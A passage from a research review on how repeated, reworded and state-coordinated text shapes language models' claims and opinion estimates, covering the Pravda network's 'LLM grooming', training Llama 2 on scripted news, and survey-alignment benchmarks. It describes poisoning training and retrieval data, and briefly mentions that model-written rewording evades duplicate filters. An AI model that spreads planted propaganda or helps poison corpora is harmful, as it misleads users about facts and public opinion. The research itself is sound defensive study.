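| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten copies from ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three wordings from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies from three outlets, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

Repetition affected Llama 3.2 only when the copies came from different outlets. This seems to contradict Schuster and colleagues, who found that the same 3-billion-parameter model favored a table that one user had repeated. The most likely explanation is that Schuster and colleagues asked models to choose between two conflicting versions, while Metales and colleagues asked whether a single claim was true. If so, the question format may determine whether a model responds to copies or to sources.

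More copies sometimes had less effect. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. Prompt length doesn't explain the drop for phi4, because the model accepted claims about as often when the three copies were mixed with seven unrelated reports as when they appeared alone. Perhaps the models treat ten identical reports as a sign that a claim is unreliable.

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim that came in three different wordings but only 76% of those that came in identical copies, so a reworded press release would persuade it more than a reprinted one. When a note said the reports shared a source, it accepted none of the claims. This was an overreaction, since it had accepted 64% of them after a single report with no note. The model treated the note as a general warning instead of counting the copies as one report, and with the note it also rejected true claims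 about invented people.

Removing the copies before a model reads them worked better. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues showed each model only one report from every group of detected copies. The share of copied lies that the models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while the share of true claims they accepted fell by at most 4.2 points. At first, the detector compared five-word sequences, as many deduplication programs do, and caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that a model had rewritten. Comparing the names and numbers in the articles instead caught most of the rewrites.

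### Disputed questions

Invented facts are useful for experiments because a model can't already know the answer. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, instead used 1,635 real and often controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether the diamond industry helps development in mining regions, and collected web documents arguing each side. These questions are closer to matters of opinion, but the experiments measured the model's own answer, not its estimate of other people's answers.

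Naphade recorded each model's answers to a sample of 200 questions without any documents, then added as many as ten documents arguing against each answer. The documents were either all different or reworded versions of a single document.

| Model | Answer changed, different documents | Answer changed, one document reworded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7% | 75.6% |
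| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

In all four models, the rewordings changed more answers than the different documents did. With 200 questions, chance could explain the smaller gaps, but it is less likely to explain why all four models went the same way. When Llama-3.1-70B was given only one or two documents, different documents changed more answers, but the rewordings overtook them as the number increased.

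Repetition may not be the only reason. A model wrote the rewordings, and they may have been clearer than paragraphs taken straight from web pages. In Naphade's published examples, one of the documents against the diamond industry is just a bibliographic reference to a study of mining and farming in Liberia. A set of ten different documents could include several as unpersuasive as that.

Naphade then started the models with one document on each side. The models changed their answers less often, and additional rewordings lost their effect more quickly than additional different documents did. This suggests that showing a model both sides could reduce the influence of repetition. But different documents had a consistent advantage only in Llama-3.1-70B, and rewordings were more effective in some tests of smaller models.

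Asking for step-by-step reasoning changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point, but this is a weak test of reasoning because the request came after the model had answered. Models' answers about what influenced them were also unreliable. On 26% of questions, Llama-3.1-70B correctly identified the document whose removal would change its answer most.

### Four models, four patterns

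*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, September 2026) describes a test in which models played social media users. Each model scrolled through five feeds of four posts and could comment, share or do nothing. One post appeared in all five feeds. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment. The table gives the average difference in ratings between repeated and new statements, across 100 statements.

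| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues asked for the other ratings to find out whether repetition affects judgments of truth in particular. In Gemma, repetition raised truth ratings most, as the illusory truth effect would predict. In Qwen, it raised every kind of rating, importance most of all, which looks more like a general preference for familiar statements. Llama rated repeated statements as slightly truer but less important and less interesting. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change significantly.

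Schuster and colleagues also tested these versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama, and all three favored repeated text, so Llama's tiny response here is further evidence that the effect depends on the task as well as the model. The other posts in the feed also mattered, as differences between feeds accounted for 25.3% of the variation in ratings. The model, the type of rating and repetition together accounted for 6.4%.

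The comparison also can't show whether five appearances do more than one, because the repeated statement had appeared five times and the new statements not at all. The models may have commented on the repeated post in the simulation, and those comments could have influenced the later rating.

### What current models do

Apart from GPT-5-nano and the Gemini models, the models in these tests were all fairly small or old, with freely available weights. Two studies from late 2026 include stronger models, but neither covers public opinion.

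Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models invented disputes between sources and varied whether the reports relied on independent evidence. This changed the models' choices by 70.2 percentage points in GPT-5.4, 55.0 in Claude Opus 4.7, 26.9 in Kimi-K2.6 and 0.7 in GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol may still be able to recognize copies. Swapping the sources' track records changed its choices by 100 points, so it may have relied so heavily on past accuracy that independence made almost no difference.

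In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), Shao, Rezaei and Kamali used a problem with an exact solution. A model reads six reports about a hidden state that is either 0 or 1, three from each of two sources. Each report is correct 65% of the time. The prompt also states how strongly the errors of reports from the same source are correlated. If that correlation is zero, three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports. They count as 1.7 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.3 at 0.6, and one at a correlation of 1, when the later reports repeat the first.

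The four models the researchers tested (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) adjusted to the stated correlation on average. Their mean score was 0.259 on a measure where a model that ignored the correlation would score 0 and an exact calculation would score 0.428.

Shao and colleagues then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. When the reports' errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly and gave worse answers because they discarded good evidence. The instruction helped Claude Haiku 5.5 when the later reports were pure repeats and hurt it when they were independent. Whether counting each source once helps therefore depends on the evidence. The rule suits one person's repeated posts if the question is how many people agree, but it is too strict for posts from members of the same campaign, who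 may each sincerely hold the view even though they share a script.

Making a model harder to sway can also make it harder to correct. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted the answers of sources described as reliable less often, 27% of the time compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, although the suggested answer was right in half of the cases.

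### From claims to opinions

The closest test with opinions, *PERSPECTRA* (2026), asks models to count views rather than people. Models read paragraphs that reword the same opinions several times, then report how many distinct opinions there are. One paragraph, for example, had eight versions of four opinions. The models tended to count too many. On the 47 hardest paragraphs, which all 12 models got wrong, 71.5% of their answers were too high and 24.6% were too low. If models mistake rewordings for separate opinions, they might also mistake one person's rewordings for several people's views, but the test doesn't measure that.

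No published study seems to have had a model read forum posts or product reviews, some by the same person, and then estimate how many people share a view. A simple experiment could reuse the posts about the fictional town's market street, adding 160 more from one of the 40 opponents among the town's 100 residents. All 260 posts would fit in a prompt of about 13,000 tokens, and the model would answer the same two questions as in the proposed training experiment.

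A current model that can reason before it answers might list the names and report 40%, so the researchers should also ask for an immediate answer and try versions in which one person posts under several names. Giving the same posts to human readers would show whether people or models are more easily misled.

A model that passed this test could still learn the wrong thing from the same posts in training. It can compare copies that appear together in a prompt, but in training the copies may be thousands of documents apart, and each one adjusts the model's weights without the others there for comparison.

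## State-coordinated text and deployed chatbots

China's Publicity Department, a Communist Party body, scripts some of the news that papers across the country print. Other papers, phone apps and ordinary websites then repeat the wording. A model trained on Chinese web text therefore learns from repeated sentences that seem to come from many writers but have one source. This coordinated text is the only kind of repeated opinion that researchers have traced from a corpus to commercial chatbots. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces it through six studies, none of which could establish the whole path alone.

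### From newspapers to a corpus

They started with CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus that draws on Common Crawl and contains 189.5 million Chinese documents. They compared these with two collections of state-coordinated writing: newspaper articles that an earlier project had identified as scripted, and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the party's official study app. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the paper's companion website, gives the method. The researchers broke each text into overlapping five-word sequences and measured the overlap between two texts by cosine similarity. If no sequence occurs twice in the same text, this is

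k / √(ab),

where a and b are the numbers of sequences in the two texts and k is the number they share. A document counted as a match if its similarity to either collection reached 0.2. Two texts with 500 sequences each would have to share 100.

This test is much looser than the ones developers use for deduplication. Two such texts would have a Jaccard index of 100/900, or 0.11, and the FineWeb2 settings would almost never flag them. So the matches can include full reprints, pages that borrow a few paragraphs, and pages that quote an official speech at length to criticize it.

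The researchers found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. The rate was far higher for documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. It peaked at 24% for keywords about the party's plenums, the meetings of its Central Committee.

According to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*, about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains. The other 2.7 million (approximately) were elsewhere on the web, where neither a reader nor a crawler could easily identify the original author.

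The researchers also note that the matches are 41 times as common in CulturaX as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because it includes state-coordinated text from any site but Wikipedia's text only from Wikipedia itself.

### What commercial models could recite

AI companies don't publish their corpora, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs that commercial models had learned the same material. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were distinctive of state-coordinated media and 1,000 from general Chinese web text. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the first half of each phrase and asked for the rest. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, which Waight and colleagues describe as matching or exceeding the rate for the general phrases.

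*Memorization Evidence*, another page on the companion site, explains that completions did not have to be exact. A completion counted if its edit distance from the real ending, as a fraction of length, was below 0.4, which permits seven wrong characters in an ending of 20. A model might also guess some endings without having seen the sentence, because official prose is full of stock phrases. *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, states that the rate would have been nearly zero if the models had not stored the phrases. This is an assumption, because the test included no model known to be free of such text. Still, the companies are unlikely to have kept out wording so widespread on the Chinese web.

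The researchers repeated the test in 2026 on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and reported higher rates of memorization. Some of the increase may come from changes in the test. The newer models could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, and the scoring program looked for the ending anywhere in the reply, so a longer reply gave it more chances to find a match.

### Adding scripted news to a model

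To test whether the text also changes a model's opinions, Waight and colleagues continued training Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, separately on three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other news from state-controlled outlets, and general text from CulturaX. They then compared each model's answers about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics with those of a version that had received only instruction training.

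After training on just 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favorable answer in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the research team in Good Authority, gives an example. When the team asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model said it was, while the model trained on state-coordinated articles denied it and called China a democracy. But the 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favorable, not by how much, so most of the differences could have been smaller than this one.

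*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that scripted news and both control corpora made answers more favorable. General Chinese text had the smallest effect, ordinary state-controlled news a larger one, and scripted news the largest. Some of the shift therefore comes from training on Chinese text of any kind, but the rest depends on who controlled the writing.

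The experiment doesn't show that repetition caused the extra effect of scripted news, because the researchers varied the number of articles, not the number of copies of each one. Scripted articles may also praise leaders more openly than other state news, or discuss them more often, which could also explain the effect. A direct test would compare three models, one trained on 6,400 different scripted articles, one on 640 of them repeated ten times, and one on the same 640 without repeats. Any difference between the last two would be an effect of repetition.

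The scripted articles also came at the very end of training, and the team warns that recent training text influences models more. Llama 2's earlier training data was mostly English, so there was little Chinese text to offset the articles' influence. The same number of articles scattered through the training of a large commercial model would probably have much less effect.

The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with writing systems similar to Chinese, such as Japanese. These languages share tokens with the Chinese articles, so a change in what the model associates with a token can affect several languages at once.

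### The same question in two languages

If state-coordinated text has influenced commercial models, their answers about China should be more favorable in Chinese than in English. In *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, Waight and colleagues first tested this on GPT-3.5, with questions such as whether a named politician is a good leader. Nine annotators, who didn't know which language each answer had come from, judged the answer to the Chinese version more favorable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, which was not significantly different from chance. This suggests that the model isn't simply more polite about everything in Chinese.

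The researchers then took 822 political questions that real users had asked ChatGPT in Chinese and translated them into English. The Chinese answers were more favorable to China's government nearly 75% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet and around 68% for GPT-4o. In this test, a model from the same company judged each company's answers. The annotators had found a similar result for GPT-3.5, which makes it less likely that the judges' bias produced the difference.

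The last study covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language, so text in that language comes largely from one country's media. *Cross-National Audit* describes about 135 political questions per country, which each model answered in English and in the local language. A judge model saw both answers, each in both languages, in random order and decided which was more positive about the leader or institution.

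The local-language answers were more favorable where the press was less free. For Claude 3 Sonnet, they were more favorable in 75% of comparisons for countries rated "very serious" on the World Press Freedom Index, and in 54% for countries rated "good". GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern, so it isn't limited to retired models.

The newer audit excluded every question that a model refused to answer in either language, whereas the original paper kept refusals. GPT-5.5 refused only 2.5% of questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%. The results for DeepSeek therefore cover only the two-thirds of questions it answered, which are probably the less sensitive ones.

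The comparison also can't show which answer is distorted. Foreigners write most of the English text about Turkmenistan, and they may be harsher on its government than people who live there. The answers could differ because of propaganda in one language, hostility in the other, or a real difference of opinion between the people who write in them.

### Censorship can look like repetition

The cross-national result is equally consistent with repetition and censorship. Suppose that 80 texts praise a policy and 20 criticize it. A propagandist who adds 320 copies of the praise raises its share of the corpus to 400 out of 420, or 95%. A censor who deletes 16 of the critical texts raises it to 80 out of 84, also 95%, so the proportions in a model's training data would be the same either way. Deduplication could remove the propagandist's copies but couldn't restore the texts the censor deleted.

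Governments that control the press usually both censor criticism and repeat their own messages, and the press freedom index doesn't separate the two. In Good Authority, the team leans toward censorship as the explanation, because when a country bans criticism of its government, the text available for training becomes less critical. The 24% match rate and the recited phrases show that repetition also occurs in China, but not how much it contributes to the difference between Chinese and English answers.

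The formal style of scripted news could also contribute, since Llama 2 favored newspaper-style claims over social media posts in the experiment with invented biographies. During post-training, developers may also train a model to be more cautious in some languages or about some governments. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* concludes that models can extend a government's restrictions on political speech to people outside its borders, and that the causes are unclear. The Llama 2 experiment at least shows that training text can shift opinions in this way, though not how much of the shift in commercial models it explains.

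All six studies concern a model's own answers or the text behind them. None of the researchers asked a model to estimate how many Chinese people approve of their leaders. A model could praise the government in Chinese and still give the same estimate in both languages. Its own answers also might not predict whether its estimate is too high or too low. Official articles often describe the public as united, which could raise the estimate, while training text about censorship might lower it.

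Such an estimate would be hard to check even if someone collected it. People who fear punishment may not tell a pollster what they think, so the population share is uncertain in the countries where coordinated text is most common.

### The Pravda network

The Chinese scripts were written for human readers, and Waight and colleagues found no evidence that governments had written for chatbots. A Russian operation may have targeted chatbots. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes the Pravda network as about 150 seemingly independent websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites mostly republished material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials.

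In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded that the network's main goal was probably to manipulate AI rather than to reach people. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that this tactic is now called "LLM grooming".

A month later, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten chatbots. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* reports that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33.55% of answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%. Of the answers that took a position, 41% were false. NewsGuard did not publish results for each chatbot.

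*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found a much lower rate. On April 22, 2025, the researchers put 13 English prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, four times each in Manchester and four times each in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda website.

They criticize NewsGuard for not releasing its full prompts or scoring rules, for using obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and for counting claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard's breakdown has a separate category for debunking, so the last complaint is presumably about how it classified particular answers, which outsiders can't check without the full set of answers.

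### Where 33% and 5% come from

The kind of prompt made a large difference to whether chatbots cited the network:

| Prompts in the Harvard study | Answers | Citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Five adapted from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five matching obscure Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |
| Three on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

The researchers attribute the citations to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. If someone asks about a supposed laboratory in Armenia that only Pravda has written about, a search engine can return only Pravda's articles. When mainstream outlets have covered a claim, their articles displace the network's in the results. An audit can therefore get a high or low figure depending on how many of its prompts concern obscure claims.

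But the mix of prompts can't explain the whole difference. Even if all 21 false answers had come from the five NewsGuard prompts, the rate on those prompts would have been 21 out of 160, or 13%. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the choice of chatbots, the wording, the claims tested or the scoring. Gemini alone gave 14 of the 21 false answers, so adding or removing one chatbot can change the total greatly.

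Live search adds another source of variation, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat an article published too recently to be in its training corpus. UTS (2025) describes an informal rerun in November 2025 in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims NewsGuard had tested, including one that Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social, and linked to fact-checkers. The claims had been in the news for months by then, so search engines may simply have had better pages to return.

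The Harvard study is less convincing as evidence against grooming through training data. Its main argument is that Pravda citations appeared only for narrow claims, but a model that had learned a false claim in training would have no website to cite. Only four of the 34 answers that cited Pravda used it to support a false claim, so at least 17 false answers need another explanation. Almost all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, while most of the false answers came from Gemini.

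The data void explanation is also compatible with deliberate flooding. A propagandist has the most effect per article when writing about a subject that nobody else covers, and the Harvard researchers acknowledge that someone could create a void on purpose. In a void, a few articles from one source can make up close to 100% of the corpus text on the subject, so the propagandist hardly needs to duplicate them.

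### How much of the network reached Common Crawl

A later audit makes training an unlikely explanation for NewsGuard's figure. *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), counted articles from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl. There were only 37 in November 2024, four months before NewsGuard published its results. Models of the time could hardly have got much of the English site from Common Crawl, though they could have learned the claims from the Russian outlets that the network copied, or from text that companies crawled for themselves. DFRLab also describes the earlier investigations, including NewsGuard's, as showing an effect on what chatbots retrieve.

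By November 2025, the count had risen to roughly 40,000. The website provides a map of its pages, which makes it easy for crawlers to copy them all. Models trained since then may have had far more of the network in their training data than any model in the two audits.

DFRLab's conclusion that this material will "almost certainly skew" future answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy is too strong for the evidence. One crawl has about two billion pages, so 40,000 articles would be 0.002% of it even if they were all in the same crawl, and developers' filters might remove many of them. Graf and colleagues did shift small models' preferences with planted text at 0.001% of the corpus, but all their texts promoted one of three companies, whereas the Pravda articles cover many subjects. A few hundred articles could be most of the training text on an obscure subject, but those on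 the war in general would be among millions of others.

DFRLab couldn't check whether a model had learned the Pravda articles. It needed a large base model with public weights, and the one it used, Llama 3.1 405B, has a training cutoff of December 2023, before the network had published most of its content. DFRLab instead tested older propaganda by giving the model the start of an article and letting it continue. The model reproduced almost all of a 2023 article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, about biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times.

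By contrast, it didn't recite anything from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian operation called Doppelgänger, although nearly 10,000 of that site's pages were in the archive. How often an article was crawled may have mattered more than how many articles there were, which would fit the experiments on memorization. DFRLab takes the lack of recitation as a sign that Meta may not have trained on those pages. That is possible, but a model can also learn a claim from a text it can't recite.

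In another operation, Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms, built sites that load their articles with JavaScript. Common Crawl doesn't run JavaScript, so it archived empty pages instead of the articles. But paid press releases on the same sites didn't depend on JavaScript, and the model could recite one about a Chinese television documentary.

Repeating the Harvard prompts with search switched off would help distinguish retrieval from training as the source of a false claim. If a chatbot repeats the claim only when it can search, the source is the material it retrieves. If it also repeats the claim without search, and an older model with an earlier cutoff does not, training is the more likely source. Neither audit made this comparison. Both audits tested whether chatbots accept false statements of fact, so even a rate of 33% would not measure how chatbots estimate public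 opinion.

### State media beyond China and Russia

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, the October 2026 dataset of state media articles, gives an idea of how much such text exists in other languages. The researchers searched the FineWeb corpora for websites of state outlets and found 118 million articles in 114 languages. They separated outlets whose editors are independent of the government, such as the BBC, from those the government controls.

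In the English crawls, the controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% of all pages to 0.19% over the same period, so controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% of English pages to 0.18%. Their share of state media pages rose sharply after 2024 mostly because independent publishers told crawlers not to collect their pages, and those pages fell several-fold. When publishers protect their work from AI companies, outlets that want to be copied make up a larger share of the remaining news.

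The classification also affects the trend. The researchers applied 2025 labels to every year. In those labels, the US government's foreign broadcasters, including Voice of America, change from independent to controlled. With 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

State media make up a far larger share of web pages in languages with little text online. They account for 17.8% of pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. Government-controlled outlets produce 58.5% of the Uyghur state media pages, or about a tenth of all Uyghur pages. The share in Norwegian Nynorsk is 7.7%, but all of it comes from independent broadcasters, so a high share isn't always a sign of propaganda.

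For Chinese, the figure is 0.2%, much lower than the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. They matched text while the other project counted websites, and the corpora and definitions also differ. If only 12% of matching documents come from known government or news domains, counting by domain would find about 0.2% in CulturaX as well. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, but it suggests that an audit of websites can miss most of the coordinated text in a language.

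Volume can also misrepresent a dispute between governments. The researchers compared Russian and Ukrainian state-controlled media and found 215,984 English articles from Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones, a ratio of 53 to 1. Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the extracted statements on most topics about Crimea. The balance was much closer in the two countries' own languages. Someone who asks a chatbot about Crimea in English is therefore relying on state media in which the Ukrainian side barely appears, although most English text on the subject comes from other sources.

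The same researchers showed that retrieval alone can change answers. They gave four models state media articles, then asked which country owned each of 251 disputed territories. Articles from one country's outlets shifted answers toward that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. Articles from all the claimants' outlets made answers more consistent across languages but also produced the largest drops in agreement with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their measure of accuracy. The models were GPT-4o and older or smaller ones, so current chatbots might handle conflicting sources better.

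### Filtering by source

Developers could leave propaganda out of the corpus. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the report on an open multilingual model, describes removing websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtering Russian-language text by topic. The developers explain that whatever contradicts the government is suppressed in Russian data, and that a model might learn hate speech and justifications for the war from it. They also cite NewsGuard's audit.

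Removing websites from training data takes little work and is easy to explain, but it misses text that has been copied to other sites. If a developer removed every match from a known government or news domain in CulturaX, state-coordinated text would fall only from 1.64% of Chinese documents to about 1.44%. NewsGuard sees a similar limit to blocking the Pravda network, which keeps adding new domains. The network also mostly republishes material from other sources, so blocking all of its sites would leave the originals in place.

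Matching the text itself, as Waight and colleagues did, would catch many more copies. But someone would first have to collect the scripts, and the filter would also remove criticism that quotes them. Rewriting the scripts with a language model would evade the filter, as it evaded the duplicate detector in the news experiment.

Filtering by topic doesn't require recognizing a source, but it removes more than propaganda. Russians who oppose the war also write about it in Russian, and so do Russians who support it without instruction from the state. If a developer discards their texts along with the scripted ones, the model has to learn what Russians think from what people write about them in other languages. Its answers about the war may well become more accurate, but its estimate of Russian public opinion could get worse, because the filter also removes the views of sincere supporters, who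 are still part of the population.

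## Benchmarks that compare model answers with survey answers

The audits of chatbots and state media had no reliable survey to compare answers with, so they couldn't be used to measure how far those answers were from public opinion. In an opinion benchmark, researchers ask a model survey questions and score how closely its percentages match the respondents'. Most benchmarks have measured the model's own answers, but some newer ones measure its estimates of public opinion.

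### How distance becomes a score

A benchmark needs a survey question, the percentage of people who chose each option, the model's percentage for each option, and a measure of the distance between the two sets of percentages. The human percentages should come from a large sample, because chance variation in a small one could look like an error by the model. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models imitate only about 100 respondents per question, but the human percentages come from the full surveys.

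The simplest distance is total variation,

TV = ½ Σ |p_k − q_k|,

where p_k is the share of people who chose option k and q_k is the model's share. It equals the fraction of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match.

Total variation ignores the order of the options, which is why Santurkar and colleagues chose a different measure for OpinionQA, their benchmark of Pew questions. If everyone answers "a great deal", total variation treats a model that always answers "a fair amount" as no better than one that always answers "not at all". The Wasserstein distance also counts how many steps the answers have to move. For N ordered options,

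W = Σ |P_k − Q_k|, and alignment = 1 − W/(N − 1),

where P_k and Q_k are the shares that fall on option k or an earlier one, and the sum runs from the first option to the second-to-last. Alignment is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the largest possible mismatch. With four options, the model that always answers "a fair amount" gets 0.67 and the one that always answers "not at all" gets 0.

Suppose a survey asks how much people trust their city council. The table compares the public's answers with those of two models and with an even split across the options.

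| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all | Total variation | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | | |
| Model A | 70% | 20% | 5% | 5% | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Model B | 20% | 25% | 35% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Even split | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.20 | 0.83 |

For model A, the cumulative shares are 70%, 90% and 95%, compared with 40%, 70% and 90% for the public. The differences are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, so W is 0.55 and alignment is 1 − 0.55/3, or 0.82. For model B, the differences are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.10, which also add up to 0.55. But the models lean in opposite directions, since the share with at least "a fair amount" of trust is 70% for the public, 90% for model A and 45% for model B. An even split across the answer options, which requires no knowledge of the question, scores better than both models on both measures.

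*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 erred in opposite directions on a question about vaccine safety, with Wasserstein distances of 0.67 and 0.56 from the survey answers. Gemini 3 Flash came closer, at 0.38, and its average answer almost exactly matched the respondents' average. But it gave one option 63% of the time and the neutral option only 1% of the time, while a quarter of the real respondents chose the neutral option.

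### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

OpinionQA (Santurkar et al., 2023) contains 1,498 questions from 15 Pew surveys, with results for the American public and for 60 demographic groups. Every group's answers were closer to the overall public's than any of the nine tested models' answers were. Most of the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Telling the models to answer as members of a particular group modestly improved the match with that group, but the models still matched some groups better than others.

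Models trained with human feedback generally did worse than base models. Alignment with political moderates was 0.822 for ada, a small OpenAI base model, and 0.705 for text-davinci-003. On most questions, text-davinci-003 was as one-sided as it had been about Joe Biden, so its answers resembled the most common opinion among liberals and moderates but did not reflect the disagreement within either group.

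Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their benchmark, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is based on how far each distribution is from the average of the two. Like total variation, this distance ignores the order of the options.

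The one Anthropic assistant tested gave answers most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The model was far more certain than any country's public. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose the economy.

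Asking the model how someone from Russia would answer made its responses more similar to Russians' overall, but sometimes produced a stereotype. When asked this way whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model assigned a probability of 73.9% to "morally unacceptable" and 0.5% to "morally acceptable". In the survey, more Russians called it acceptable (42.1%) than unacceptable (about 31%).

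Questions asked in Russian without naming the country did not produce answers closer to Russians' than to Americans'. This is compatible with the finding that chatbots describe China's government more favorably in Chinese, because an answer can become more favorable to a government without matching what its citizens tell pollsters.

### When the order of the options decides the answer

Both benchmarks take the model's answer from the probabilities it assigns to the letters A, B, C and so on. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested whether those probabilities depend much on the questions. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and shuffled the answer options. All the models had a substantial bias involving the letter A, whatever answer it stood for. When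 averaged over the different orders, base models' answers were split nearly evenly among the options on every question, including whether the respondent had given birth in the past year.

A model that always splits its answers evenly among the options will most closely match whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern on the census questions and then on the questions from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. In OpinionQA, base models had best matched low-income people, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, whose answers are the closest to an even split within their categories. The models had matched people over 65 and widowed people worst, and those groups' answers are the furthest from an even split. The same pattern explains the close match between an OLMo model and Mongolia.

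The results of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues weaken the earlier finding by Santurkar and colleagues that training with human feedback shifted models from the views of poorer people toward those of richer ones. The differences were already small. Ada's alignment was 0.833 with people earning under $30,000 and 0.807 with those earning $100,000 or more, while text-davinci-003's was 0.692 and 0.708. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options in other orders and got similar results. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that order and letter biases could still explain the shift, since it largely disappeared in their own averaged results.

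Newer work still finds large order effects. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the options moved models' average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a question with four options, that is 0.6 of the step between adjacent options, which is more than the 0.55 of a step between the public and either model in the city council example.

Models' answers may also depend on the apparent politics of the person asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) applies OpinionQA's measure to six models, including GPT-5, and attributes part of the bias such audits detect to models agreeing with whoever seems to be running the test.

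### Probabilities, repeated answers and stated percentages

Researchers can avoid using the letter probabilities by having a model write many answers or state the percentages outright. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* compares these methods on political questions, international questions and interest in books. The prompts named a group, such as Democrats, and some also included that group's real results on five similar questions. The table gives the average total variation from the human answers, so lower is better.

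| Method | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the answer letters | 0.550 | 0.495 |
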